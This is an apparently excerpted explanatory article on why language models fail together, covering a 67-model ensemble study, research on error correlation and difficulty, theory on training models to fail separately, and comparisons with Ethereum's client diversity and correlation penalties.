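*Model Redundancy Doesn't Mean Safety*, a trade-press article from TeckNexus, describes a study of 67 models that increasingly fail together, but doesn't name a paper. The study is probably *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a June 2026 preprint by Josef Chen of the company KAIKAKU, because the preprint covers the same subject and the same number of models.

Chen collected answers from models by 21 providers. On 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong. A method that picks one of the models' answers to each question could therefore score at most 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so perfect selection could add 11.2 percentage points.

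Real selectors gained almost nothing. On an easier mix of questions, a program trained to pick the best model for each question scored 90.6%, against 90.1% for always using the best one overall. Chen also asked GPT-5-mini to choose, and it picked the same model every time. Majority votes among three models did worse, scoring on average 10 points below the best of the three on hard questions, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. That average covers all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models. But when Chen combined models of similar accuracy, a varied group beat repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

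How often all the models failed together depended on the format of the questions. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, every model was wrong on ten of the questions, or 12.7%. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 50 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is less than one in a million. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide questions that no model knows how to answer, and few users give a model four options.

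The 5.2% has a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. A few faulty reference answers or grading errors among the 17 questions would lower it, and Chen had already replaced a grading program that misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 points. Chen measured growth with the number of models, which doesn't support TeckNexus's reading that models are becoming more alike over time. Correlations between pairs correctly predicted joint failures for two models, but predicted less than half of the failures that all 67 shared.

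### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Two students who have never met may both say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because the question invites that mistake. A shared wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that one student copied from the other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to much of the research on correlated errors in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, including the paper by Kim and colleagues. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.

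Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. Kim and colleagues had assumed that all the wrong options were equally likely to be chosen. Jo and colleagues estimated a difficulty for each answer option and an ability for each model, then checked whether models still agreed more than these estimates would predict. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than predicted.

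However, the estimate of difficulty depends on which models are in the data. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed almost independent, because any question they all missed counted as hard. Adding other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, revealed the similarity among OpenAI's models. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of errors without assuming that the models influence or resemble each other, so statistics alone cannot settle how alike the models are.

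An operator with two models loses the same amount whether the models fail together because some cases are hard or because their errors share a cause. In the earlier example, both models were wrong in 5.5% of cases. Difficulty alone could produce this if two cases in 11 are hard, each model independently gets 55% of the hard cases wrong, and neither errs on the rest. A shared cause could also produce it if every model is wrong on the same 5.3% of cases, perhaps because they all learned the same false claim, and each independently errs on 5% of the others.

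The explanations differ in what they predict about adding more models:

| Number of models | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, hard cases | All wrong, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.05% | 5.3% |

A third model is quite useful if some cases are merely hard, since one of the models will probably get them right. But if the failures have a shared cause, more models are nearly worthless, as more DNS resolvers would have been against KeyTrap. We can't tell these situations apart from the figures for two models. Chen proves this in general, and recommends measuring directly how often all the models fail. His 5.2% for 67 models looks more like the last column, although a question too hard for every existing model would produce the same result as a false claim they had all learned.

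In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried a different way to allow for difficult questions. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer. The average pair still agreed on mistakes more than this baseline predicted. Jo and colleagues' warning applies here too, since the baseline comes from the same group of models.

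Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They took the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' texts together, which is greater when the texts share more patterns. After they corrected for how often each character appeared, the pairs with the least similar texts had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most similar texts. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. The relationship is modest, but an operator could use such a test to shortlist backup models before running a full comparison on its own tasks.

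### Can developers train models to fail separately?

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes the problem mathematically for a developer who has one set of training examples and wants several models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same person. Its theorems cover models that sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to accept or reject.

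They show that more models are sometimes no substitute for more data. Suppose that 1% of applicants belong to a group with an unusual but good financial history. A random sample of 100 past applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from this group. If it includes nobody, every model trained on the sample may reject the group's members, however many models the developer trains. Reducing the chance of such a gap to 1% takes 459 applicants, and reducing it to 0.01% takes 917. In the worst case, therefore, the data needed grows fairly slowly, with the logarithm of the protection wanted.

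Training is also partly random, and some errors come from this randomness. Cohen and colleagues prove that retraining helps with these errors if the training method is "replicable", meaning that with the same random choices it usually produces the same model from two different samples. The model's errors then depend mostly on the random choices, so the developer can retrain on the same data with new choices and get a model with different errors. For a case that a single model usually gets right, the chance that all of the models are wrong shrinks exponentially with their number.

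Nobody has shown that the methods used to train large language models are replicable in this sense, so the theorems apply to them only by analogy. AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, which resembles the single shared sample. If that text covers a subject badly, a fifth supplier may add little, whereas new data on the subject could improve every supplier's model.

### Votes, right answers and penalties

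Ethereum can let several clients check the same block because its rules specify how to count votes, which answer is correct and who pays when many validators fail together. Most AI applications have none of these rules.

An application's owner can require two of three models to agree, but has to decide what counts as agreement. An Ethereum vote identifies one exact block, so any program can tell whether two votes match. If one model offers a customer an £80 refund and another offers £75 and an apology, somebody has to judge whether the two offers agree. Operators often give this job to another model. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The owner also has to decide how much each model's vote should count. Ethereum weights votes by the voter's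 deposit, but models have no equivalent.

Developers can also use Ethereum's specification to establish that a minority of clients is right, as they did with Erigon and Reth on Holesky. But when one of three AI models refuses a refund that the other two would pay, there is no specification to show which of them made the mistake.

AI suppliers face nothing like Ethereum's correlation penalty. A supplier normally charges the same price whether its model's mistakes are unique or shared by every competitor's model. In the hiring example, applicants whom every firm wrongly rejects bear most of the harm, so a firm has little reason to choose a less popular model to protect them. It may also find a mistake easier to defend if every other firm made it too.

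AI use most resembles Ethereum where an ordinary program can check the answer, as with code that has good tests or a mathematical proof in a formal language. These uses don't need a vote, because one correct answer is enough if the checker can identify it. Chen's best model solved 82.5% of 63 difficult programming problems, while 92.1% were solved by at least one of 18 models. With a reliable checker, an operator could reach 92.1% by trying all 18. The Colombian law questions had no such checker, so the 15 models together did worse than the best one alone, even though at least one of them gave the right answer 98.4% of the time. Tests for code can miss errors too, as they did with the Rootstock client.

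Forecasts can also be checked against right answers, but only later. A forecasting service could use past results to weight the models and pay suppliers according to how much their forecasts improve the combined one. A supplier whose model repeated the others' mistakes would then earn very little, much as under Ethereum's correlation penalty. Going by Spiro's correlations, the suppliers of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro would together have earned little more than one of them alone.
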